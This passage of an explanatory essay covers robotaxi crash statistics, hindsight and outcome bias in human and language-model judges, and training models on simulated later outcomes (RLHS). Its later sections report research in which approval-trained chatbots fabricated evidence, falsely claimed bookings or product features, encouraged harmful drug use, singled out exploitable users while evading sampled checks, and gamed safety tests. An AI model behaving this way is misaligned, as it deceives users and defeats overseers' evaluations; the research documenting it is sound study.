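Driverless taxis provide unusually good data for such a comparison, because companies count their miles and the police count crashes. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In September it said its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, an 82% reduction (quoted in Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That works out to about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 expected for human drivers. The company also reports a 95% reduction in serious crashes (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

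In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body independent of Waymo, found a smaller advantage. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The institute counted crashes from 2021 to 2024 that were serious enough to report to the police, and compared Waymo with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years.

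Part of the gap probably comes from which crashes are counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison over 7.1 million Waymo miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

The results also varied by city. The institute found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Austin, Waymo crashed more often than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin accounted for only 8% of Waymo's miles even by June 2026, so its result is probably based on much less driving than the others.

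The harder dispute is over which human drivers to compare with. Waymo uses the average human crash rate in the areas where it operates and counts crashes regardless of fault. Hughes (2026) objects in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that human crash data are easy to get, while the equivalent data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through. People also don't report some crashes, so researchers often adjust the human rate upwards. The size of the robotaxis' advantage then depends partly on that adjustment.

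An average also includes people driving old cars without modern safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that tested whether this explains Waymo's lower claim rate. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. The age of the cars therefore seems to account for very little of Waymo's advantage.

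None of these benchmarks exactly matches how a robotaxi passenger would otherwise have travelled. Someone who would have called an Uber should compare the robotaxi with Uber drivers, whom Chen and Shladover included in a 2024 comparison of crash rates in San Francisco. Someone who would have taken the train has added a car journey, and should compare the robotaxi with the train. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis needs to know how many passengers of each kind there are. A regulator deciding whether Waymo's software is good enough might compare it with the best software available, which could make an 82% reduction look inadequate.

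Crash rates also don't show whether a robotaxi harmed a particular person, just as survival rates couldn't show whom drug 2 had killed. The roughly 185 injury crashes might all have happened with human drivers too, or some might have hurt people who would have been safe with a human driver.

Beckers and colleagues imagine a passenger, Bob, whose autonomous car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle. The car's designers allow drivers ten seconds to take over, and the collision was eight seconds away, so the car didn't alert him. The manufacturer compares Bob's injuries with the worse ones he would have suffered if the car had done nothing. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have steered round the obstacle and escaped unhurt. To decide between them, someone would have to find out how fast Bob can react.

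## Experiments on how people judge decisions once the result is known

Anyone who investigates Bob's crash will already know he was injured, which can distort their view of the car's decision in two ways. They may overestimate how predictable the injuries were, which is hindsight bias. They may also judge the odds correctly but still rate the decision as worse because he got hurt, which is outcome bias.

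### One operation with two endings

Baron and Hershey tested for outcome bias by giving 20 students identical medical decisions with different results. In the best-known case, a 55-year-old man has stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated this decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average they gave it 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died.

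Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered replication in which each of 692 people saw only one version. In half of the versions the patient made the decision himself.

| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Effect size *d* | *d* in the 1988 experiment |
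|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. The last two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the 1988 figures come from comparing ratings by the same student, but the effect is clear and not small.

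*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, included a stricter test, in which one physician's patient died and another's survived. The patient who died had apparently faced a 2% risk, and the one who survived had faced 8%. The physician whose patient died had therefore made the better decision, but received an average rating of 0.88, compared with 1.66 for the other physician.

Baron and Hershey asked their last eight students whether results should count, and seven said no. Those seven still gave higher ratings after successes. In their replication, Aiyer and colleagues found the same among people who said that results should not count (*d* = 0.64), but this group had only 44 people, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. The other participants mostly thought the result should count, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. So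 most people in the replication held a different standard from the researchers, rather than failing to meet their own. Their standard is familiar from the debate about moral luck.

In medical cases, raters may suspect that the physician knew more than they were told. Baron and Hershey therefore also used gambles, and told raters that a fair roulette wheel settled each one. In one gamble, a man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, raters gave his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they gave his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Across all the gambles, the actual result moved ratings by about 10 points, and the result of the rejected option moved them by about 5. A judge who learns how a rejected AI recommendation would have turned out is therefore likely to be biased too, though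 less strongly.

Results also affected whom people trusted. In another experiment, a classmate drew cards for both players, once from a deck of unknown composition and once from an ordinary one. A red card won each player $20. When the classmate started with the unknown deck and won twice, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the classmate who lost had the better reason to switch decks, since a black card from the unknown deck suggests that it contains fewer red ones.

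### How likely it seemed beforehand

The standard demonstration of hindsight bias is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). People read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some of them also read a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred, though for most of these readers the sentence was false. People who weren't told an outcome gave the British a 34% chance of winning and the Gurkas 21%. Those told that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57%, and those told that the Gurkas had won put the chance of a Gurka victory at 38%.

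Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and the reported outcome seemed more likely in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. People who thought the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

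Fischhoff calculated that reporting an outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds. If that happened to the owner of the small firm, a 15% risk of the new supplier failing would seem like about 26% once it had failed. The switch is worth making at any risk below 25%, so a sound recommendation would seem too risky, even if the owner had no outcome bias.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, showed how knowing the outcome can make a reasonable decision look negligent. They gave 76 students a recorded hearing about a new drawbridge in Duluth. If ice or a loose boat got stuck under it in winter, the river could flood. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so hiring an operator made sense only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Witnesses testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the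 past 60 years, but had never risen as high as the bridge.

One group decided in advance whether the city should hire the operator. Other groups heard the same evidence in a trial after a flood and were told to use only what the city could have known when it decided.

| Group | Share who thought the city should hire, or should have hired, an operator |
|---|---|
| Before any flood | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
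| After a flood | 57.7% (15 of 26) |
| After a flood, with a warning about hindsight | 56.0% (14 of 25) |

The sample was small, and a trial may put people in a mood to blame someone. Kamin and Rachlinski also raise the possibility that people underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet. If so, the planners were the ones who misjudged the risk, and other judgments made at approval time could have the same problem. The two groups disagreed, but the experiment can't show which was closer to the true chance of a flood, because that chance is unknown.

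Hindsight bias is fairly modest when averaged over many studies. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, or a *d* of about 0.35. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, found a *d* of 0.39 across 95 studies. The effect was larger for general-knowledge questions than for real events and case histories, which are closer to the decisions people make with AI.

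Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study, lists a success by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 people and a *d* of 0.60. It also lists two failures, whose titles and main findings are so similar that they may describe the same data. One of them, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no difference between judgments made with and without the outcome. An exploratory analysis of the combined data gave a *d* of only 0.12. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports the bias in an experiment with professional judges, so it isn't confined to students.

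### When a result is fair evidence

Sometimes people are right to think less of a decision because it went badly. Hershey and Baron (1992) examined when this is justified in *Judgment by outcomes*. Lipshitz (1995) replied in a paper also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, which describes them as objecting that research on such judgments had failed to establish a bias. Lipshitz thought the objection rested on a logical mistake, and that researchers could study how people judge by results without settling whether they are wrong to do it.

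A simple calculation shows how much a result can reveal. Suppose an AI system's recommendations are equally likely to be careful or careless, and a judge can't tell them apart. Careful ones fail 8% of the time and careless ones 20%. After a failure, the chance that the recommendation was careful is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.08}{0.5 \times 0.08 + 0.5 \times 0.20} \approx 29\%$$

After a success, the probability that the system was careful is 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.80), or about 53%. A failure should therefore lower the judge's opinion a lot, while a success should raise it only slightly. If the same system is either always careful or always careless, it takes seven successes to make up for one failure.

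One failure is still weak evidence, since more than a quarter of failed recommendations were made carefully. A long record is much better evidence. Over 100 recommendations, a careful system should have about 8 failures and a careless one about 20. A judge who calls a system careless if it fails 14 times or more will wrongly label about 3% of careful systems and miss about 5% of careless ones. These error rates assume that the failures are independent. If one recession bankrupts a dozen suppliers at once, the judge learns much less than from a dozen independent failures.

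A fair inference of this kind might explain part of the gap in the ratings of the bypass operation, but probably not all of it. The raters knew the risk of death, but Baron and Hershey concede that the raters may not have believed that this was all the physician knew. If the raters suspected carelessness and used the figures above, the chance that the decision was careful would differ by about 25 percentage points between the two outcomes. To justify the gap of 1.36 points that Aiyer and colleagues found for physicians, a careful decision would then have to deserve about 5.5 points more than a careless one, on a scale that spans only 6 points.

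That explanation can't account for the roulette gambles, because the raters knew the odds and nobody could have influenced the wheel. Baron and Hershey also ran a version of the medical cases in which the physician who made the decision didn't carry out the operation, so a death was not evidence of that physician's surgical skill. They excluded raters who thought the result should count. The bias was smaller but still there, and it extended to predictions of the physician's future competence.

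AI users rarely see the forecast behind a recommendation, let alone a reliable failure rate, so results should matter more to them than to these raters.

### Remedies

Warning people doesn't seem to help much. In the flood experiment, the judge told one group that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of ways events might have turned out differently. This lowered the share who blamed the city by less than two percentage points. Kamin and Rachlinski also reviewed earlier research, in which telling people to try harder, rewarding unbiased answers and explaining the bias had all failed.

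The more successful studies gave people something specific to do, such as writing down reasons why another outcome might have occurred. The students in the flood experiment only had to think about it, which may be why the instruction failed. Even the better techniques only reduced the bias, and Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce hindsight bias didn't report smaller effects than other studies. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, is more optimistic about instructing jurors before a trial. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others in which drawing attention to the decision maker's intentions before asking for a rating reduced outcome bias.

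An alternative is to hide the result from whoever judges the decision. This is difficult in a trial, because the jury can guess that something went wrong. It is easier with AI advice, which usually leaves a written record. A firm could save each recommendation with the forecast behind it, remove anything that reveals the outcome, and ask a reviewer to rate it. It would have to include advice that worked out, because a reviewer who saw only failures would soon notice. The reviewer could then look at the results and give a second rating. The result couldn't have affected the first rating, and the firm would still learn whether the forecasts were any good.

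### From physicians to AI systems

The bypass experiments suggest that people's judgments depend on who made the decision. After a success, people rated physicians and patients almost the same, but after a death they rated the physician half as high as the patient. An AI system that recommends a treatment resembles the physician in that someone else bears the risk. But the experiments are about human decision makers, so they can't establish whether people judge an AI more harshly than a person after the same result. People might penalize the AI as much as the physician, more if they expect machines not to make mistakes, or less if they blame the doctor who accepted the advice.

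The raters also had nothing at stake and had never met the patient, whereas a user who rates an AI's advice has often just gained or lost something by it. Baron and Hershey didn't test how people judge their own decisions, and an owner who approved the supplier is partly judging his own decision. The large replication used only one medical case. Neither it nor the original had a group that rated the operation without learning the result, so we don't know whether death lowers the rating, success raises it, or both. This makes it hard to estimate how far hindsight would move the rating a user gave at the time.

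### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model instead of a person to rate AI outputs. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested several models for hindsight bias using short descriptions of everyday situations. Each model estimated how likely an outcome was, either without knowing what had happened or after it was told that the outcome had occurred and to ignore that knowledge.

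In Fischhoff's experiments, people who knew the outcome gave estimates that were too high. When told the outcome, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower estimates than they had without it, as if they were overcorrecting. The drop was at least 1.2 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.8 for Sonnet. When Jhang removed the instruction to set the outcome aside, Sonnet's estimates rose by 3.9 points, so the prompt's wording clearly mattered. The situations came from a public dataset that the models may have seen in training. Jhang had predicted a rise, so the drop needs to be tested separately.

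By contrast, *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues in which language models showed much larger hindsight effects than people when judging legal responsibility. Newer models may be better at setting aside a known outcome. It may also be easier to do so when estimating a probability than when assigning blame, which Jhang's test didn't ask about.

Model judges can also be swayed by other people's verdicts, which often accompany news of a bad result. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two model judges checked a database transfer, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also seen a supposed expert's false report that the transfer had failed. That judge gave the work 0.70 instead of 0.99 and failed it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies the influence of earlier scores. It tested remedies on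 only one combination of model and task, where neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect.

Asking a judge to explain its decision may not reveal its bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), model judges favoured answers labelled as recent. They also favoured answers labelled as written by a person over those labelled as written by a language model. Their explanations almost never mentioned the labels.

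Nakayashiki's experiment shows how a single unlucky result can affect later decisions. Many AI agents write themselves notes after a task and read them before the next one. In 256 invented office tasks, such as sending invoices, an agent had a choice of two tools. Records of at least 180 runs per tool showed that the better one succeeded 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. The agent chose the better tool, which then failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the full record, and chose a tool for the next run.

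Across 11 models, the fresh session picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time on average. With an irrelevant note instead of the lesson, it did so 0.4% of the time, even though it still had the information about the failure. Qwen 3.8 Max picked the worse tool in 39% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect.

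Some of these choices were defensible. When the record didn't say that failures were independent, a recent failure could have been a sign that the tool had just broken, and the effect was about four times as large in those cases. But the lesson gave the model no new evidence about the tools.

Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. Telling the model to judge the decision by what was known before the result lowered the rate of picking the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after successes and failures, and allowing the model to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Simple instructions therefore helped these models more than they helped the students in the flood experiment, though this wasn't true of every model. Mistral Large 4 picked the worse tool in 17% of cases with the original instructions, and in 18% and 15% with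 the two revised versions.

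## Training models on ratings given before and after the result

A single unlucky run misled some of the models in Nakayashiki's experiment. But training draws on thousands of results, so luck mostly averages out, and a model may learn more from ratings given after the result than from ratings given before it. Liang and colleagues tested this in *RLHS* by training the same models on each kind of rating. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a second model to simulate the results that the judge sees before rating.

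### Foresight value and hindsight value

The method starts from the user's utility, which adds up how well things go for the user after the conversation:

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The conversation ends at step $k$, and $N$ is the horizon. At each step $t$, $r$ scores the state of the world $s_t$ and the user's action $a_t$ according to the user's preferences. The discount $\gamma$ is below 1, so later steps count for less.

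Nobody knows $U$ when the conversation ends, so the judge needs an estimate. Liang and colleagues define two:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and $EU(s,z)$ is the utility the user can expect in that state of mind if the world is in state $s$. The foresight value takes $s$ from $b(z)$, the user's beliefs, which the AI has just influenced. The hindsight value takes $s$ from $W$, a world model that predicts events without access to the conversation. The user's state of mind still affects the hindsight value through what the user does, but it no longer affects how the simulated events turn out.

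Suppose again that the small firm's owner accepts the new supplier, and that leaving out the 10% risk makes the owner 99% sure of success.

| Who predicts the result | Expected gain after a full report | Expected gain after a report without the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | $6,000 | $9,600 |
| A world model that puts failure at 10% | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| A world model that puts failure at 20% | $2,000 | $2,000 |

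The assistant gains $3,600 in predicted value by misleading the owner when the owner makes the prediction, but gains nothing when a world model makes it. This is true even of the world model with the wrong figure, because its error is the same whatever the assistant tells the owner.

The mistake can still make the advice worse. A world model that estimated a 30% chance of failure would value the switch at −$2,000 and train the assistant to advise against a good supplier, while one that underestimated the risk would train it to recommend bad ones. Hindsight ratings also don't reward the assistant for mentioning the risk if the owner would accept either way, but only if the warning leads to a better decision, as it might for a firm that one failure would bankrupt.

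Liang and colleagues also prove that cutting the horizon to $N$ steps changes the difference in utility between two ways of advising by at most $\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible values of $r$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $r$ runs from 0 to 1, total utility can't exceed 10, and the bound is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof relies on discounting, so it is of little use to anyone who cares about a harm in the distant future as much as one tomorrow.

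### The shop experiment

Liang and colleagues tried the method on chatbots that advised people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and wants to pay as little as possible. The chatbot has a list of the features of three products, which the customer can learn about only by asking. Some entries are blank, so the list may not show whether a product has the feature the customer needs.

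The advisers were small models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. A 70-billion-parameter Llama played the customer and simulated the results. It visited two stores, decided what to buy in each, and chose the store with the better service. In one condition, it chose right after the conversations. In the other, called partial hindsight, it first learned whether its purchases met the requirement. The training data included 10,000 comparisons for each of the three kinds of advice.

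The true utility of a visit follows a simple rule:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one scores 1 and the dearer one 0.77.

| How Llama 2 learned | Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | True utility |
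|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight simulated by the adviser's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings produced almost perfect satisfaction but advice that was worse than buying nothing. Since no visit can score below −1, at least 71% of these customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. The last row supports the argument about inaccurate world models, because the small model predicted results less accurately, but training on its simulations still raised utility above zero. The results for restaurants and courses showed the same pattern.

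*Machine Bullshit*, by Liang and colleagues, reports that chatbots in this kind of shop more often claimed that a product had a feature it lacked after they were trained on satisfaction. The rate of these false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, the rate of positive claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

### Two hundred real shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and gave each of them one shopping task and one of two versions of the Llama 3 adviser. Participants could ask about the feature and the price before deciding. They rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and a return counted as regret.

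| Measure | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The advisers' first ratings differed by only 0.05, which is well within chance, so a company comparing them on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either. After the result, the gap was more than a point. First ratings were clearly correlated with true utility for the adviser trained on hindsight, but there was no significant correlation for the other adviser. How far people can trust their own approval may therefore depend on whether a developer has already trained the model to win it.

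The experiment makes hindsight unusually easy. The requirement was part of the task, so a purchase either met it or didn't, and the customer found out within minutes. Participants spent about five minutes on the products and would never own them. The choice of a supplier or a medical treatment is harder to judge, and its results may take years to appear. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages may need more elaborate simulations. In long tasks, training on hindsight ratings may also bring back multi-step reward hacking, which MONA tries to prevent.

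The evidence that the simulated customer resembles real ones is also limited. Its choice of store matched that of the majority of 30 people in all ten test scenarios, but a simulator that matched the majority only three times in four would still get all ten right about 6% of the time.

With partial hindsight, customers learn only about the product they bought, so they can't penalise an adviser for hiding a better one. In one failure, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers have them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained adviser mentions only the $950 one and calls it the only suitable one. The customer buys it and finds that it has adjustable racks, so the advice looks good even though the customer spent $180 more than necessary.

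Asking which of two results is better also loses information about the stakes, as in Christiano's bridge example. This matters little in the shop, because a bad purchase costs about as much as a good one gains. But suppose owners compare the result of switching suppliers with the result of staying put. Switching turns out better nine times in ten, so the reward model learns to score it about 2.2 points higher. It would learn the same gap if a failure cost $1 million, and owners who followed the advice to switch would then lose $91,000 on average.

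### Earlier experiments on winning approval

Two 2024 studies had already trained models on approval and checked what else changed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had real people evaluate models that answered questions about long stories and wrote short programs. The evaluators had three minutes to check an answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to check a program.

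After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. Evaluators also became worse at spotting errors, accepting 65.1% of wrong answers about the stories in one version of the experiment, up from 41.0% before RLHF, and 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read.

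The study was influential, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later criticized its setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model wasn't given the stories at all. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it may learn to sound correct instead. Wen's team replied that judges with limited information were part of the design, though their paper hadn't mentioned this.

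Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three training runs with a newer model, full stories and a few smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again with the newer model, accuracy barely beat chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests on people or rerun the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problems. The evaluators in the original study were fooled, but the result now looks like evidence about models that lack the information to answer, and much weaker evidence about RLHF in general.

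*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is about ratings from users instead of paid evaluators. The researchers repeatedly trained a version of Llama 3 that had already had safety training, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and received an error message that the user couldn't see. It learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather. In another task, it learned to encourage users who wanted permission to take drugs.

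Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved well with the rest, so a check on a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the chatbot's harmful behaviour but improved its scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

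Later ratings may not help, even though Williams and colleagues list users' short-sightedness among the causes. In one of their tasks, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and could try it before giving further ratings. The simulation made the experience pleasant, so the chatbot learned to leave out the dangers and persuade users to try it. These users rated with hindsight, but too soon to account for the harm. Williams and colleagues call the setup unrealistic because it assumes that every user has a good experience.

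More capable models don't reliably resist this pressure. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models on three adapted versions of these tasks, in which half of the simulated users were vulnerable to exploitation. In the therapy task, larger models exploited vulnerable users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). When users asked a general chatbot about harmful actions or politics, larger models exploited vulnerable users more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the reversal to details such as whether the instructions gave the model the role of a therapist. All 11 models were fairly old and small (at most 14 billion parameters), so the pattern may not extend to current commercial systems.

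### Whether approval ratings cause sycophancy

These experiments make approval look like the obvious source of sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how it could be. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

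Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of training. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model agrees 20% of the time. If every agreeing answer gets half a point more reward than every correction, agreement rises to 29% at $\beta = 1$ and 40% at $\beta = 2$. If corrections get half a point more, agreement falls to 8% at $\beta = 2$. A model that never agreed before training would stay at zero, whatever the rewards. Training on ratings can therefore amplify or reduce the sycophancy a model already has.

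Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts containing a false belief. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The test answers came from a model instructed to agree or to correct, so they may differ from what a model would write without those instructions.

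The theory also suggests subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of half a point would keep agreement at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty prevents any rise in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. Developers would also need to detect agreement reliably, which is difficult when a model agrees by tone or by what it leaves out.

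Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the source of sycophancy in real models. They chose three models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training, and measured sycophancy with three tests. The pushback test measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The opinion test measures how often it sides with the user's stated view, so 50% is neutral. The advice test measures how much it flatters people who ask about personal problems.

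| Test and model | After initial training | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback, OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion, OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
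| Advice, SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice, OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice, Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the flattery in personal advice was present before preference training began. The largest single rise after that stage was 11.7 points, for OLMo 3 on the opinion test. It came from training on rewards that a program can verify, which don't depend on anyone's approval.

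Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern inside each model that accompanies sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. The four datasets that activated it most were all collections of example answers, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many of those examples as preference comparisons. They conclude that developers' choice of data may matter more than users' preferences. However, in all three model families, the answers people or models had preferred activated the pattern more than the rejected ones did, which is the kind of bias Shapira's theory depends on.

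The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. If agreement scores higher on a third of prompts and lower on the rest, preference training could easily raise sycophancy in some tests and lower it in others, as Yang and colleagues found. Their results do count against the common view that approval ratings are the main cause of sycophancy, at least in these models. But the largest model has only 8 billion parameters, and many of its example answers came from more advanced models that had been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy in those examples may have come from approval ratings.

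Neither paper tests training on users' clicks, which OpenAI partly blamed for GPT-4o's behaviour. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on clicks is worse than training on independent raters' judgments, because a user who holds a false belief also judges the answer that corrects it.

### Learning from later results

The 2026 systems that learn from later results mostly serve different purposes from *RLHS*, and none is its direct successor. Some train agents to complete tasks. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), a teacher model reassesses each of an agent's actions after seeing what the action led to, and the agent learns to match that assessment without seeing the result. *RELACE* (2026) compares the probability the model assigns to each of its actions with and without knowledge of the final outcome, and uses the difference to decide which actions to credit. Both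 use hindsight to identify actions that helped complete a task, but those actions may not have helped a person.

Recommender systems come closer to learning from people's later behaviour. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest rewards a recommendation for what users do afterwards, such as saving more images or exploring a new interest. Pinterest also treats a look of less than a second as a bad sign, because users are then more likely to leave. These signals reflect what users actually did, but they measure engagement, and somebody who spends all evening on Pinterest may later regret it.

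The position paper *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training should account for long-term effects on people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of agency, which reward models often miss. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes that companies offer at least one mode designed for users' long-term well-being. Users would have to choose this mode and could override its advice, which partly answers the worry that developers would decide what is good for users.

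Developers could use simulation to train for such effects without waiting years if the simulated people were realistic enough. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender on simulated reactions and attributes 48% of the simulator's errors to chance or to circumstances missing from its data, so a better model of the same data wouldn't remove them. Other errors may be easier to reduce. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that simulators trained to represent users' hidden reactions were more realistic than models that were only told to act as users, which is how the shop experiment simulated its customers.

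## Training models on an overseer's forecast instead of the result

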